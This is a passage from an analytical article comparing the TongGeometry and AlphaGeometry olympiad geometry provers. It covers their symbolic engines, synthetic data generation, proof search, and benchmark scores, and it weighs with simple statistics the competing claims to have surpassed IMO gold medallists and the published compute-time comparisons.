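The rules are a plausible cause, because other developers found gaps in AlphaGeometry's. If A, B, C and D lie on a circle and O is known to be the centre of the circle through A, B and C, then OD equals OA. According to Newclid, the solver used to miss this easy inference. Newclid's developers added a rule for it, and another that gives AR the fact that a midpoint divides a segment in half. *GenesisGeo* (2025), a technical report on another prover with a DD+AR engine, describes removing redundant rules and adding new ones to strengthen its reasoning. Removing a rule that follows from others saves time without changing the closure, while adding a new rule can let the engine solve more problems.

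Speed probably explains little of the gap. Duan and colleagues report that, on the same machine, AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 42.77 seconds on the 30 problems and HAGeo's averaged 1.75. HAGeo's engine was about 24 times faster, but by itself it solved 15 problems, only one more than AlphaGeometry's. This makes sense for programs that run until they find nothing new, since a slow engine derives the same facts a little later. Even 43 seconds is a tiny part of the 90 minutes that Zhang and colleagues allowed. Speed matters much more when a program reruns its engine for thousands of proposed constructions, which is one reason Chervonyi and colleagues built a faster engine for AlphaGeometry 2.

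The translations could also contribute, because they can include extra points, like the circle centres in Problem 1 of 2000. TongGeometry's proofs of the 2024 problem refer to four points that the contest problem doesn't name. The inscribed circle touches AC and AB at E and F, and it touches the tangents that define X and Y at e and f. The proofs list only Z as an added point and treat facts about the other four as known from the start, presumably because the translator needed them to construct X and Y. An engine working from another translation might lack those four points.

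Duan and colleagues addressed this issue when they compared HAGeo with AlphaGeometry on their own test set. For instance, if AlphaGeometry's version of a problem introduced the centre of a circle, they added the centre to their version too. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a report on two systems that its developers used at the 2025 IMO, gives another reason to think that the language matters. One of these systems, Seed-Geometry, is a major redesign of TongGeometry. Its developers replaced some long sequences of ruler-and-compass steps with single commands because the long sequences burdened both the language model and the engine.

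If translation were the main cause, each engine should do relatively better on the set written in its own language. The scores show only a slight sign of this. TongGeometry's engine solved 29% more problems than AlphaGeometry's on IMO-AG-30, which was written for AlphaGeometry, and 36% more on MO-TG-225, which was written for TongGeometry. IMO-AG-30 has only 30 problems, so this difference is very weak evidence of a translation effect.

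Zhang and colleagues attribute TongGeometry's lead to their redesigned and optimised deductive database, and describe AlphaGeometry's engine as redundant and suboptimal. Their experiments don't isolate the effects of the rules, the translations or the implementation. They tested TongGeometry without its value model and without any language model, but they did not remove individual rules, add algebraic reasoning (AR) to the engine, or give both engines figures with the same set of points.

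## Learning and searching for auxiliary constructions

With their engines alone, TongGeometry left 12 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 unsolved and AlphaGeometry left 16. To solve more, both systems needed language models that could propose useful points. Such models learn from examples, but very few human proofs of olympiad geometry exist in a form that a program can read, so both groups generated their own problems with solutions.

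### How a diagram becomes a practice problem

Inventing hard problems and then solving them would not work, because the solver would already need the skill that the examples are meant to teach. Both systems go the other way round. They draw a figure, find out what is true in it, and turn the true facts into problems:

1. The program builds a diagram, one construction at a time.
2. The symbolic engine derives the diagram's deduction closure.
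3. For each fact, the program traces the proof back to the constructions it rests on.
4. It compares these with the constructions needed to state the fact. Any construction that the proof needs but the statement does not is auxiliary.

Trinh and colleagues call the constructions found in the last step the dependency difference. The program moves them from the problem into the solution. Each training text then gives the premises, the goal and the proof, in that order. A model that learns to continue the text after the goal also learns to supply the missing points.

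### A worked example: AI = DI

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a diagram in which the traced fact is AI = DI and the auxiliary points are J and K. The equation means that AI and DI are the same line, so A, D and I are collinear. It does not mean that the lengths are equal, which is true only in triangles where AB + AC is twice BC.

In any triangle ABC, three lines meet at one point: the line through A and the midpoint of BC, the line through the points where the inscribed circle touches AB and AC, and the line through the circle's centre and the point where it touches BC. This theorem was already known, and Nalabolu and Wang (2020) present it as an interactive figure in *Concurrence of the Median, a Chord and a Diameter of the Incircle*.

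In TongGeometry's example, D is the midpoint of BC and I is the meeting point. J and K appear to be the points where the line through I parallel to BC cuts AB and AC. The table lists the constructions under that interpretation. It uses O for the circle's centre and T, U and V for the points where the circle touches the sides.

| Construction | Needed to state that A, D and I are collinear? | Needed in the proof? |
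|---|---|---|
| A, B, C: a triangle | yes | yes |
| D: the midpoint of BC | yes | yes |
| O: the centre of the inscribed circle | yes, because I depends on it | yes |
| T, U, V: the points of contact with BC, CA and AB | yes, because I depends on them | yes |
| I: the intersection of OT and UV | yes | yes |
| J: the intersection of AB with the parallel to BC through I | no | yes |
| K: the intersection of AC with the same parallel | no | yes |

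With J and K in the figure, a proof needs only the sort of rules that both engines have:

1. OT is perpendicular to BC, and JK is parallel to BC, so OI is perpendicular to JK.
2. OV is perpendicular to AB. Angles OIJ and OVJ are therefore both right angles, which puts O, I, J and V on one circle. For the same reason, O, I, K and U lie on one circle.
3. The first circle makes angle OJI equal to angle OVI. The second makes OKI equal to OUI.
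4. OU and OV are radii, so triangle OUV is isosceles and OVI equals OUI. Therefore OJI equals OKI, and OJ equals OK.
5. In the isosceles triangle OJK, the perpendicular from O meets the base at its midpoint, so I is the midpoint of JK.
6. JK is parallel to BC, and I and D are the midpoints of these two segments. Triangles AJI and ABD are therefore similar, angles JAI and BAD are equal, and AI is the same line as AD.

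The original figure has a midpoint on BC but nothing to compare it with. Adding J and K creates a smaller copy of BC, with I as its midpoint.

Whether a point is auxiliary depends on which fact the program traces. If it traces step 5 instead, J and K are part of the statement. In *EF bisects XY*, Mui solves a contest problem of this kind on a closely related figure. The problem includes the two points on the sides, and contestants have to show that the line through two points of contact bisects the segment joining the points on the sides.

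One figure can therefore provide many problems. TongGeometry's 6.7 billion practice problems come from about 71 million distinct pairs of a figure and its auxiliary points, an average of 95 goals per pair. That is still a lot of material, but it is much less varied than 6.7 billion unrelated problems would be.

Tracing back can also leave in points that the proof uses but doesn't need. To remove them, AlphaGeometry discards each subset of the auxiliary points in turn and reruns the engine to see whether the goal still follows. Ten auxiliary points have more than a thousand subsets, so this soon becomes too slow. For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues used a greedy method that tests the points one at a time and drops each one that isn't needed, so ten points take only ten tests. No remaining point can be dropped, although a different set might be smaller. They also doubled the size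 of their random diagrams.

### Random diagrams and a guided tree

AlphaGeometry chooses constructions uniformly at random from those possible at each stage. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises this way. Some constructions are compound, such as "take the centroid", and the group attributes the chance rediscovery of well-known theorems to these.

Random sampling produces many repeats. The first run gave about 500 million examples, and the engine had processed all of them before Trinh and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 100 million. Only 9% of these had any auxiliary construction, and even the longest proof, at 247 steps, had only two.

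TongGeometry treats the possible diagrams as a tree. The root is a blank canvas, each branch adds one construction, and each path from the root describes a diagram. Zhang and colleagues steer the search through this tree in four ways.

Canonical ordering reduces duplicates. Marking the midpoints of a triangle's three sides in any of the six possible orders gives the same figure. TongGeometry fixes one order for such steps and skips the others, so the engine doesn't process the same figure six times. Some duplication remained. The search followed 171 million paths, of which 143 million were distinct. About one path in six was a repeat, compared with four in five finished examples for AlphaGeometry, though the different units mean the two rates aren't strictly comparable. About a third of the pairs of figures and auxiliary points that TongGeometry found were repeats.

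A symmetry map records which objects are mirror images of each other. If B and C are a pair and the program draws the altitude from B, it uses the map to draw the altitude from C as well. J and K in the worked example are such a pair. About 61% of TongGeometry's practice problems are symmetric. Problem-setters value symmetry, and random sampling seldom produces it. Trinh and colleagues describe most of AlphaGeometry's synthetic premises as asymmetric, and count this as an advantage because such premises cover a wider range of situations.

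The replay buffer stores promising diagrams so that the search can restart from them. Without it, every search begins with a bare triangle and must rebuild a rich figure before it can find deep results. One stored diagram contains a mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and the inside of its circumscribed circle. A coach of the US team has called this the "richest configuration".

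Finally, statistics from the 196 olympiad problems weight the choice of the next construction, so the search is more likely to pick constructions that people who write such problems tend to draw.

### The dispute over human guidance

Chervonyi and colleagues object to this last feature and name TongGeometry as an example. They argue that it risks contamination by test problems, and that random diagrams may lead to new theorems that a generator modelled on human problems would be less likely to reach.

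They write that methods such as TongGeometry rely on existing problem diagrams, which is a little too strong. TongGeometry's search starts from a blank canvas and takes frequencies, not figures, from the 196 problems. The search itself found the well-known figures in its replay buffer.

Zhang and colleagues answer the point about new theorems by describing guidance as a trade-off in which the search gives up some breadth to spend more time on problems like those in competitions. They also argue that AlphaGeometry fell short of the best contestants because its generator left much of olympiad geometry underexplored.

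That explanation fits the first AlphaGeometry better than the second. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved all 30 problems, and it learned from about 300 million theorems built on random diagrams. But its developers raised the share of training problems with auxiliary points from 9% to 50% and balanced the types of question. This reduced the waste in random sampling without using human problems.

Problem 3 of the 2013 IMO somewhat supports the worry about narrowness. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it by adding a single point, the midpoint of one arc of the circumscribed circle. Chervonyi and colleagues call this construction highly unconventional because it breaks the symmetry of the figure. A generator that mirrors its steps will produce fewer such examples. Even so, 39% of TongGeometry's practice problems, or 2.6 billion, are not symmetric.

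Results from later systems don't settle the question. Seed-Geometry, the redesign of TongGeometry, still uses human statistics, drawn from more than 20 years of competitions. *Seed-Prover* reports a score one problem higher than AlphaGeometry 2's on the larger IMO set, but the two systems also differ in their engines, models and searches. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once on weighted diagrams and once on unweighted ones, but neither group's published ablations include this.

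### The language models

AlphaGeometry's language model is small, with 151 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch, first on all 100 million examples and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems with both training stages, 21 without the first and 23 without the second. The first stage helped even though most of its examples contain no added points and the engine does all the deduction during a proof search. Trinh and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the engine's deductions helps the model choose constructions. This makes sense, since an added point is useful only if the engine can deduce something from it.

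Zhang and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write computer code. The version they used has 1.3 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as AlphaGeometry's model. TongGeometry's language also looks like code. In its shorter proof of the 2024 problem, TongGeometry adds a point with `Z = ExtendEqual(A,I)`, which extends AI beyond I by its own length to reach Z.

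The Beijing group fine-tuned this model twice, to make the policy model and the value model. The value model learns from the practice problems how many constructions are still missing at each stage. In the worked example, the number is two at the start, one after the program adds J, and zero after it adds K.

Starting with a trained model may make little difference. Chervonyi and colleagues trained one version of a model with about 3 billion parameters from scratch on geometry, and fine-tuned another that had already learned from mathematical texts. The fine-tuned version made fewer errors at first, but the difference disappeared after 200 billion tokens (the small units of text that such models read), and the two performed equally well on IMO problems. Smaller models did just as well, and translating the training data into ordinary English did not change the score.

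This suggests that TongGeometry's lead does not come mainly from the size or earlier training of its models. But the benefit of earlier training disappears only if the later training is long enough, and DeepMind's was very long. The two versions also proposed slightly different points, so together they solved more problems than either did alone.

A harder problem for every system of this kind is that examples with many auxiliary constructions are rare. According to the technical report, about 90% of the problems in *GenesisGeo*'s training data need only one added point. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of examples falls exponentially with the number of steps.

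To compensate, they trained a separate policy model for long constructions, but the preprint still lists problems that need several new points as a weakness of the system. To deal with the same shortage, *GenesisGeo* adds each valid point it finds to the problem statement and then prompts its model for the next one, so every prompt resembles the one-point problems that the model handles best.

Seed-Geometry leaves the goal out of its model's input, so the model sees only the figure and learns which points tend to be useful in it. Its developers report that this made both training and solving more manageable. The drawback is that the model can't tailor its proposals to the fact it has to prove. TongGeometry's data has 95 goals for each combination of figure and auxiliary points, so many examples differ only in the goal, and leaving it out may lose less than one would expect.

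### The proof search, step by step

If the engine can't solve the original problem, AlphaGeometry's language model proposes 32 constructions, and the engine tries each one on a separate copy of the diagram. If the engine still can't solve the problem, the model proposes 32 more constructions for each copy, which makes 1,024 diagrams. The engine tries these as well, and the program keeps the 512 that the language model scores highest.

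From then on, each step starts with 512 diagrams and produces 512 × 32, or 16,384, new ones. The search stops when it finds a proof or after 16 steps, by which point it can have tried up to 230,432 diagrams. Trinh and colleagues chose 32 because it was the largest batch that fitted in the memory of their graphics cards, not because of experiments.

TongGeometry changes the order of the work:

1. The policy model proposes 256 candidate constructions.
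2. The value model estimates how far each one would leave the program from a proof.
3. The program ranks the candidates and keeps the best 64.
4. The engine runs on those 64 only.
5. If none reaches the goal, the search continues from them.

TongGeometry discards at least three-quarters of the candidates before running its engine. The engine runs at most 64 times per step, compared with up to 16,384 times in AlphaGeometry.

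The order makes a large difference on a desktop computer. If each run of AlphaGeometry's engine takes the 43 seconds that Duan and colleagues measured and occupies one processor core, a full step of its search would take about 195 core-hours. At the same speed, 64 runs would take about 46 minutes on one core, or a minute and a half on TongGeometry's 32 cores. TongGeometry has a different engine, so these are not its actual times.

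The engine can establish that a construction completes the proof, but the value model can only estimate whether it will. Because ranking comes first, a wrong estimate may lead the program to discard the right point without trying it.

Seed-Geometry returns to checking every proposal. It can do this because its engine, a rewrite of TongGeometry's in the faster programming language C++, runs roughly 100 times as fast as the original. It checks proposals while the graphics cards are still generating others. If none completes the proof, the program keeps those to which the policy model assigns the highest probability. This procedure is close to AlphaGeometry's, but with a much faster engine.

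Having the model write all the auxiliary constructions at once gave much worse results than having it write them step by step. AlphaGeometry 2 uses both approaches, in several searches that share the facts they prove.

### How much the search contributes

Trinh and colleagues reduced AlphaGeometry's beam size and search depth separately to test how much of the search was necessary. The values in the middle column below are derived from these settings.

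| Version of AlphaGeometry | Most diagrams it can try after the original | Problems solved (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 0 | 14 |
| Beam of 512, depth of 2 | 1,056 | 21 |
| Beam of 8, depth of 16 | 3,872 | 21 |
| Beam of 512, depth of 16 | 230,432 | 25 |

The language model accounts for 11 of the 25 solutions. A search with a depth of two solves seven more problems than the engine alone, using less than half a percent of the diagrams that the full search can try. Almost all of the remaining effort goes into the last four problems. This leaves a lot of room to reduce computation and helps explain how a desktop machine could compete.

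The amount of training data had a similarly limited effect. AlphaGeometry again solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of its examples. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reported strong results from only 13,000 examples, although its model was far larger and already trained to reason.

However, some search is essential. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2's models on 26 IMO problems that need auxiliary constructions. A model solved two problems when it gave only its most likely answer, and nine when it gave 32 varied answers without search. A single search worked best with a beam size of 128 and a depth of four, and a larger beam or more samples solved no additional problems. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), a more recent prover trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, uses the same settings.

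These results don't show how good the proposals are, because trying many points helps even when the points are poorly chosen. Duan and colleagues solved 25 of the 30 problems with auxiliary points chosen at random.

For TongGeometry, the main ablation removes the value model:

| Version of TongGeometry | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| Engine and policy model | 28 | 177 |
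| Engine, policy model and value model | 30 | 183 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the value model adds 7.1% on the first set and 3.4% on the second. These are relative gains, from 28 to 30 problems and from 177 to 183. As shares of the full test sets, the gains are 6.7 and 2.7 percentage points. The policy model adds far more, with 10 problems on the first set and 76 on the second. Even without the value model, TongGeometry solves more problems than AlphaGeometry on both sets.

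But the perfect score depends on the value model. Zhang and colleagues say it played a decisive part in solving Problem 6 from the 2000 and 2008 Olympiads, which they consider the two hardest problems in IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry had solved the 2000 problem without a value model, using its much wider search. Zhang and colleagues describe the value model as a way to get the last bit of performance out of 32 cores and one graphics card.

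Seed-Geometry's developers also trained a value model, but left it out of their final system after finding that its estimates contained large errors, which could make results worse when the search was extensive. With only a policy model and a faster engine, Seed-Geometry solved both of those Problem 6s.

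## What each system solved

TongGeometry, using both its engine and its language models, solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 and 183 of the 225 in MO-TG-225. AlphaGeometry solved 25 in the first set and 102 in the second. The table uses scores from Zhang and colleagues' preprint. It separates the problems each engine can solve alone from those the program solves only after its language models add points to the figure.

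| | AlphaGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | TongGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | AlphaGeometry, MO-TG-225 | TongGeometry, MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 | 18 | 74 | 101 |
| Added with language models | 11 | 12 | 28 | 82 |
| Full system | 25 (83.3%) | 30 (100%) | 102 (45.3%) | 183 (81.3%) |
| Unsolved | 5 | 0 | 123 | 42 |

### Where the lead comes from

TongGeometry solved five more IMO problems than AlphaGeometry. Its engine accounts for four of these and its language models for one. On the larger set it solved 81 more, with 27 due to the engine and 54 to the models.

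The IMO set is too easy to show how much TongGeometry's models can do. TongGeometry's engine left only 12 problems unsolved, and the models helped to solve all 12, so better models could not have raised the score. Neither program solved every problem in MO-TG-225. TongGeometry's engine left 124 unsolved, and its models helped to solve 82 of them (66%). AlphaGeometry's engine left 151 unsolved, and its model helped to solve 28 (19%).

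By a rough calculation, most of TongGeometry's advantage on this set comes from finding useful constructions. AlphaGeometry would solve about 174 problems if it kept its own engine but solved 66% of the problems left over. It would solve about 124 if it had TongGeometry's engine but still solved only 19% of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the share of solutions that each system's engine accounts for. On MO-TG-225, the share is 72.5% for AlphaGeometry and 55.2% for TongGeometry. On the IMO set, the shares are similar, at 56% for AlphaGeometry and 60% for TongGeometry. So AlphaGeometry doesn't always depend heavily on its engine, but it did on MO-TG-225, where its language model contributed unusually little.

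A stronger engine can do more with the same added point, so TongGeometry's engine may account for some of the 54 problems. Giving each engine the other system's constructions would help separate the effect of the engine from that of the constructions, though someone would first have to translate every construction between the two languages.

### Five problems out of 30

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry both solved 25 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. TongGeometry also solved the other five, which AlphaGeometry did not. The sign test, a standard way to compare two solvers on the same problems, ignores every problem on which they had the same result, so it counts only those five, all in TongGeometry's favor.

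If the programs were equally good, each of the five problems would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all five favouring TongGeometry would be 1 in 32. An exact two-sided test also counts the case where all five favour AlphaGeometry, which gives p = 0.0625. This is above the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance.

TongGeometry solved all 30 problems, and AlphaGeometry solved 25. Because AlphaGeometry missed only five, even a perfect score could not make the difference between the two systems statistically significant at the usual threshold.

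If AlphaGeometry's 2020 proof is excluded because Duan and colleagues found an error in it, the programs differ on six problems and the p-value falls below 0.05, to 0.031. But this corrects only one of the two systems. Duan and colleagues describe TongGeometry's technical details as unavailable, so they could hardly have checked its 30 proofs in the same way. It would therefore be unwise to base the conclusion on whether the p-value is above or below 0.05.

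The perfect score also doesn't rule out failures on similar problems. A program that solves 90% of such problems would still get all 30 right on about one in 24 sets of that size.

Difficulty for contestants doesn't fully explain which five problems AlphaGeometry missed. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, identify two of them as Problem 3 of 2021 and the second item made from Problem 1 of 2008. The IMO normally uses Problem 3 for a very hard problem, but Problem 1 is the easiest slot on the paper. AlphaGeometry also solved Problem 6 of 2000, Problem 3 of 2015 and Problem 6 of 2019, which Trinh and colleagues list as the three hardest for contestants among those it solved. On the easier problems, they found no correlation between contestants' scores and the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs. They trace many of AlphaGeometry's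 limits to its deduction tools, which are much more basic than the ones people use. A contestant may know a theorem that settles an easy problem in two lines, while the program has to build the same argument from small steps and may need to add extra points to the diagram.

### Stronger evidence, from a less neutral test

TongGeometry solved 81 more problems than AlphaGeometry on MO-TG-225, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published totals don't show which problems each program solved, but TongGeometry failed on 42, so AlphaGeometry can have solved at most 42 that TongGeometry missed. If it solved all 42, TongGeometry solved 123 that AlphaGeometry missed. Even with this split, the least favourable to TongGeometry, the sign test gives a p-value below one in a billion.

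But a p-value measures only the effect of chance. TongGeometry's developers chose and translated the 225 problems, and the same pool helped to shape TongGeometry's training data. Both could bias the comparison, even if the developers didn't mean to favour their own program. Testing thousands more problems chosen in the same way would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't remove any bias.

DeepMind's researchers assembled IMO-AG-30 before TongGeometry existed, so nobody could have chosen its problems to suit TongGeometry, but the set is too small to measure TongGeometry's lead well. MO-TG-225 is large enough, but TongGeometry's developers built it, so they could have chosen problems that suit their system.

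The Beijing group must have run AlphaGeometry on MO-TG-225 themselves, because there was no earlier AlphaGeometry score on that benchmark. For IMO-AG-30 they report 25, the same number that DeepMind had published. The preprint does not make clear whether they reran the program or took the score from the 2024 paper.

Zhang and colleagues gave every system 90 minutes per problem. They describe the desktop machine that ran TongGeometry. For AlphaGeometry, they cite 246 processor cores and four graphics cards, the hardware it needs to finish the IMO problems within 90 minutes, but they do not say whether it had this hardware for MO-TG-225.

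AlphaGeometry could have solved far fewer problems on less hardware. Each run of its engine takes 43 seconds on one core, so a machine with 32 cores could complete about 4,000 runs in 90 minutes. The first two steps of its search need up to 1,056 runs, but the third alone needs up to 16,384. On TongGeometry's desktop, the search would usually run out of time during the third of its 16 steps.

In DeepMind's test on the IMO set, a two-step search cut the language model's contribution from 11 problems to seven. If AlphaGeometry lost the same proportion on MO-TG-225, a full search would have added 44 problems there instead of 28, for a total of 118. This is only a guess about a harder set of problems, but it would still leave AlphaGeometry 65 behind TongGeometry. The unknown hardware makes the size of the gap uncertain but is unlikely to change which system solved more. It particularly affects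 the figure of 28, on which any comparison of the language models depends.

Every problem in MO-TG-225 fits TongGeometry's language, because the developers wrote the set in that language. Zhang and colleagues say that they translated each problem into the language each model required, and they report no exceptions. If AlphaGeometry's language couldn't express any of the problems, those presumably counted as failures for AlphaGeometry, because they divide both scores by 225.

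If 50 of the 225 problems could not be expressed, AlphaGeometry would have solved 102 of the other 175, or 58%. For its rate to match TongGeometry's 81%, about 100 would have to be inexpressible, which seems far too many given that the Beijing group says it translated them all.

### The same program at 99%, 83% and 45%

AlphaGeometry's score depended heavily on the choice of problems. It solved 83% of IMO-AG-30 and 45% of MO-TG-225, but on a third set, an older collection of 231 problems, it solved 98.7%, or all but three.

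Other methods also do much better on the older collection than on the IMO problems. Trinh and colleagues report that Wu's method solved 75% of the older problems and a third of the IMO problems. AlphaGeometry's engine, using human-written construction rules instead of the language model, solved 92.2% of the older problems and 60% of the IMO problems. Duan and colleagues call the older problems relatively simple.

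They don't think IMO-AG-30 is especially hard either. Its problems average 2.85 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, based on ratings from users of a Chinese platform for olympiad mathematics. A set of 409 olympiad problems compiled by Duan and colleagues averages 3.47.

An easy set also limits how large a lead can be. On the collection of 231 problems, a perfect program could beat AlphaGeometry by only three problems, or about 1 percentage point. On IMO-AG-30, the largest possible lead is 17 points, which TongGeometry achieves. On MO-TG-225, the largest possible lead is 55 points, and TongGeometry leads by 36. Its lead is about twice as large on MO-TG-225 as on IMO-AG-30, partly because AlphaGeometry left a larger share of the problems unsolved.

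### Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO

Testing a program on a problem written after its training avoids doubts about the training data. Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO nearly qualifies, but Zhang and colleagues say only that it had few documented solutions at the time of training, so the training text may have contained one or two.

The problem concerns a triangle ABC with incentre I and points X and Y on BC. The line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inscribed circle. The line AI meets the circumscribed circle again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants must prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

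TongGeometry's shorter proof adds one point, Z, which makes I the midpoint of AZ. In ordinary language, the argument goes like this:

1. Turn the figure through 180 degrees about I. The inscribed circle lands on itself and A lands on Z. The side AC lands on the parallel tangent through X, and AB lands on the parallel tangent through Y. Z therefore lies on both of those tangents. TongGeometry gets the same result from pairs of congruent triangles.
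2. K is the midpoint of AC and I is the midpoint of AZ, so triangle AKI is a half-size copy of triangle ACZ. Angle AIK therefore equals angle AZC. In the same way, angle AIL equals angle AZB.
3. ZY is parallel to AB, and Z lies on the line AP. The full angle between ZP and ZY therefore matches the one between AP and AB. Because A, B, C and P lie on a circle, it also matches the one between CP and CB. This puts C, P, Y and Z on one circle. A similar argument puts B, P, X and Z on another.
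4. The first circle turns angle AZC into angle PYX, and the second turns angle AZB into angle PXY.
5. Angle KIL is the sum of AIK and AIL, so it equals PYX plus PXY. These are two of the three angles in triangle PXY. The third is YPX, so KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

The point Z connects two parts of the figure that are otherwise barely related. A proof can use Z to double the lengths from A to the midpoints K and L, which links the angles at I to B and C. Z also lies on both tangents, which links those angles to X and Y.

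The formal version has 33 steps. TongGeometry's second proof has 46 and constructs the same point differently, as the intersection of the two tangents. It then has to prove that Z lies on AI and that I is the midpoint of AZ, which the first proof does not have to prove separately. The two proofs are closely related, so counting them as independent discoveries would overstate their difference. The gold medallist who checked them accepted both.

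We can't infer much from this result about TongGeometry's lead over the first AlphaGeometry, because Chervonyi and colleagues treat the problem as outside that program's language and give no result for it. One success is also too few to estimate how often TongGeometry would find the right construction in a new contest.

### AlphaGeometry and the ten proposals

Zhang and colleagues also tried AlphaGeometry on the ten problems that TongGeometry had generated for competitions in 2024. AlphaGeometry solved three, but the researchers do not say which ones.

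The proposal that the Beijing league chose indicates the level of difficulty. An acute triangle ABC has altitudes AD, BE and CF. The line through F parallel to AC meets BC at G. The circle through C, F and G has centre O and meets AC again at P. The line through P parallel to DE meets AD at Q. Contestants must prove that OD equals OQ.

TongGeometry started from facts that its engine had already proved and never had to solve a problem someone else had set, so its record on these ten does not count as a matching score of ten out of ten. Its engine also needs auxiliary constructions for every problem in TongGeometry's collection, but it can prove almost half of the problems in MO-TG-225 without any.

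A 2023 IMO gold medallist and a student member of the Chinese national team then narrowed the selection further by examining a batch of candidates before the group submitted any. The ten were therefore problems that experienced contestants thought suitable for a competition, drawn from a collection in which every problem needs an added point, so it is not surprising that they were hard for AlphaGeometry. A fairer comparison would also test TongGeometry on ten difficult problems from AlphaGeometry's synthetic data.

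Even without the selection, ten problems would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, which includes AlphaGeometry's 45% on MO-TG-225. The test does show that TongGeometry can generate contest problems that AlphaGeometry can't solve, but it doesn't show that TongGeometry is the better solver.

The competitions' decisions do not show which of the ten proposals were hardest. The organiser of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad said one proposal missed the shortlist because the competition already had many geometry problems of similar difficulty. He also heavily edited the wording of three proposals, including the two he shortlisted.

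### Three claims to have passed the gold medallists first

Three groups have announced the first AI system to beat the average IMO gold medallist at geometry. They used two different tests.

| Source | Date | System | Test | Score | Gold average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | April 2024 | AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | IMO-AG-30 | 27 | 25.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | December 2024 | TongGeometry | IMO-AG-30 | 30 | 25.9 |
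| Chervonyi and colleagues | February 2025 | AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO-AG-50 | 42 | 40.9 |

Sinha and colleagues were the first to pass 25.9 on the 30-problem test, by adding two problems solved by Wu's method to AlphaGeometry's 25. Their result appeared eight months before the TongGeometry preprint, which used the same 30 problems but does not cite it.

The earlier margin was thin, however. If AlphaGeometry's disputed proof does not count, the combined score drops to 26, unless Wu's method also solves that problem. That is still above the human average, but only by a tenth of a problem, or less than one mark out of seven. The human average includes part marks and the program's score does not, so such a small difference is weak evidence of better performance. The combined score also comes from two separate programs, and the one that supplied the two extra solutions does not produce proofs that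 people can easily read.

TongGeometry's claim is stronger because it is a single system and its lead of 4.1 problems does not depend on how anyone converts the human marks. It was also the first of the three to solve every problem in the set.

Chervonyi and colleagues write that AlphaGeometry 2 surpassed an average gold medallist "for the first time". In a footnote, they set aside the claim by Sinha and colleagues because it covers only some of the IMO's geometry problems. The footnote does not mention TongGeometry, but the same objection applies because TongGeometry was tested on the same 30 problems.

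AlphaGeometry 2 has the best claim to have beaten the gold medallists if the test covers all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024 and any problem that a program's language can't express counts as a failure. But it leads them by only 1.1 problems out of 50, so its result is open to the same doubts about part marks as the one from April 2024.

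## Computing budgets and the claim of less than half the time

The claim that TongGeometry took "less than half the time" compares its 38 minutes with AlphaGeometry's 90, which is 42% as long. The phrase appears in the opening of the South China Morning Post story, which The Star in Malaysia also published as *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry*.

The developers worded the comparison more carefully. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that TongGeometry took "a maximum of 38 minutes", whereas AlphaGeometry needed 246 processor cores and four NVIDIA V100 graphics cards "to reduce solve time to under 90 minutes". Their point was that few people have access to such a machine. The ratio between the two times is hard to interpret because 38 minutes is a measurement and 90 minutes is a limit.

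### A measured time and a calculated machine

The Beijing group charted how many seconds TongGeometry took to solve each IMO problem on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900KF processor.

DeepMind's researchers fixed the time and calculated the machine. IMO contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, and Trinh and colleagues wanted to know how much hardware AlphaGeometry would need to keep to that. They worked it out from a run on a much larger system:

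1. They ran the 30 problems on a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers, which hosted the symbolic engine. Each problem also had four graphics cards for the language model.
2. When AlphaGeometry finished a problem early, its share of the workers went to the problems still running.
3. For each problem, they recorded how long the engine took. This stays roughly the same across the partial solutions in a search.
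4. From the engine's time and the speed of the language model, they calculated how many workers the problem would have needed by itself to finish within 90 minutes.

Suppose the engine takes 43 seconds on each diagram, the average that Duan and colleagues measured, and the search finds a proof after 31,000 diagrams. One worker would need about 370 hours. Dividing the work among 247 workers would cut this to 90 minutes.

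A problem needs fewer workers if its figure is simpler or its proof is found sooner. A single worker count for the whole test has to be high enough for the most demanding problem, so with that many workers AlphaGeometry would finish most of the others well before the 90 minutes were up.

DeepMind's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists 250 workers, which is presumably 246 rounded up. To match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, Trinh and colleagues ran a different program, the engine with human-written construction rules, on 250 workers for 90 minutes.

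The ratio of 42% depends on the time limit DeepMind chose, because AlphaGeometry can do the same amount of work in less time with more workers. Trinh and colleagues also studied a limit of four and a half hours per problem. If the work divides evenly, AlphaGeometry would need about 82 workers to meet that limit, and TongGeometry's 38 minutes would be 14% of it. With about 580 workers, AlphaGeometry would also finish in 38 minutes, provided its graphics cards could keep up.

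Zhang and colleagues gave TongGeometry a 90-minute limit, the same as AlphaGeometry's. The two systems' slowest times can't be compared because nobody has published a measured time for AlphaGeometry on a machine of this size.

### From minutes to core-hours

Core-hours give a better measure of how much work each program did.

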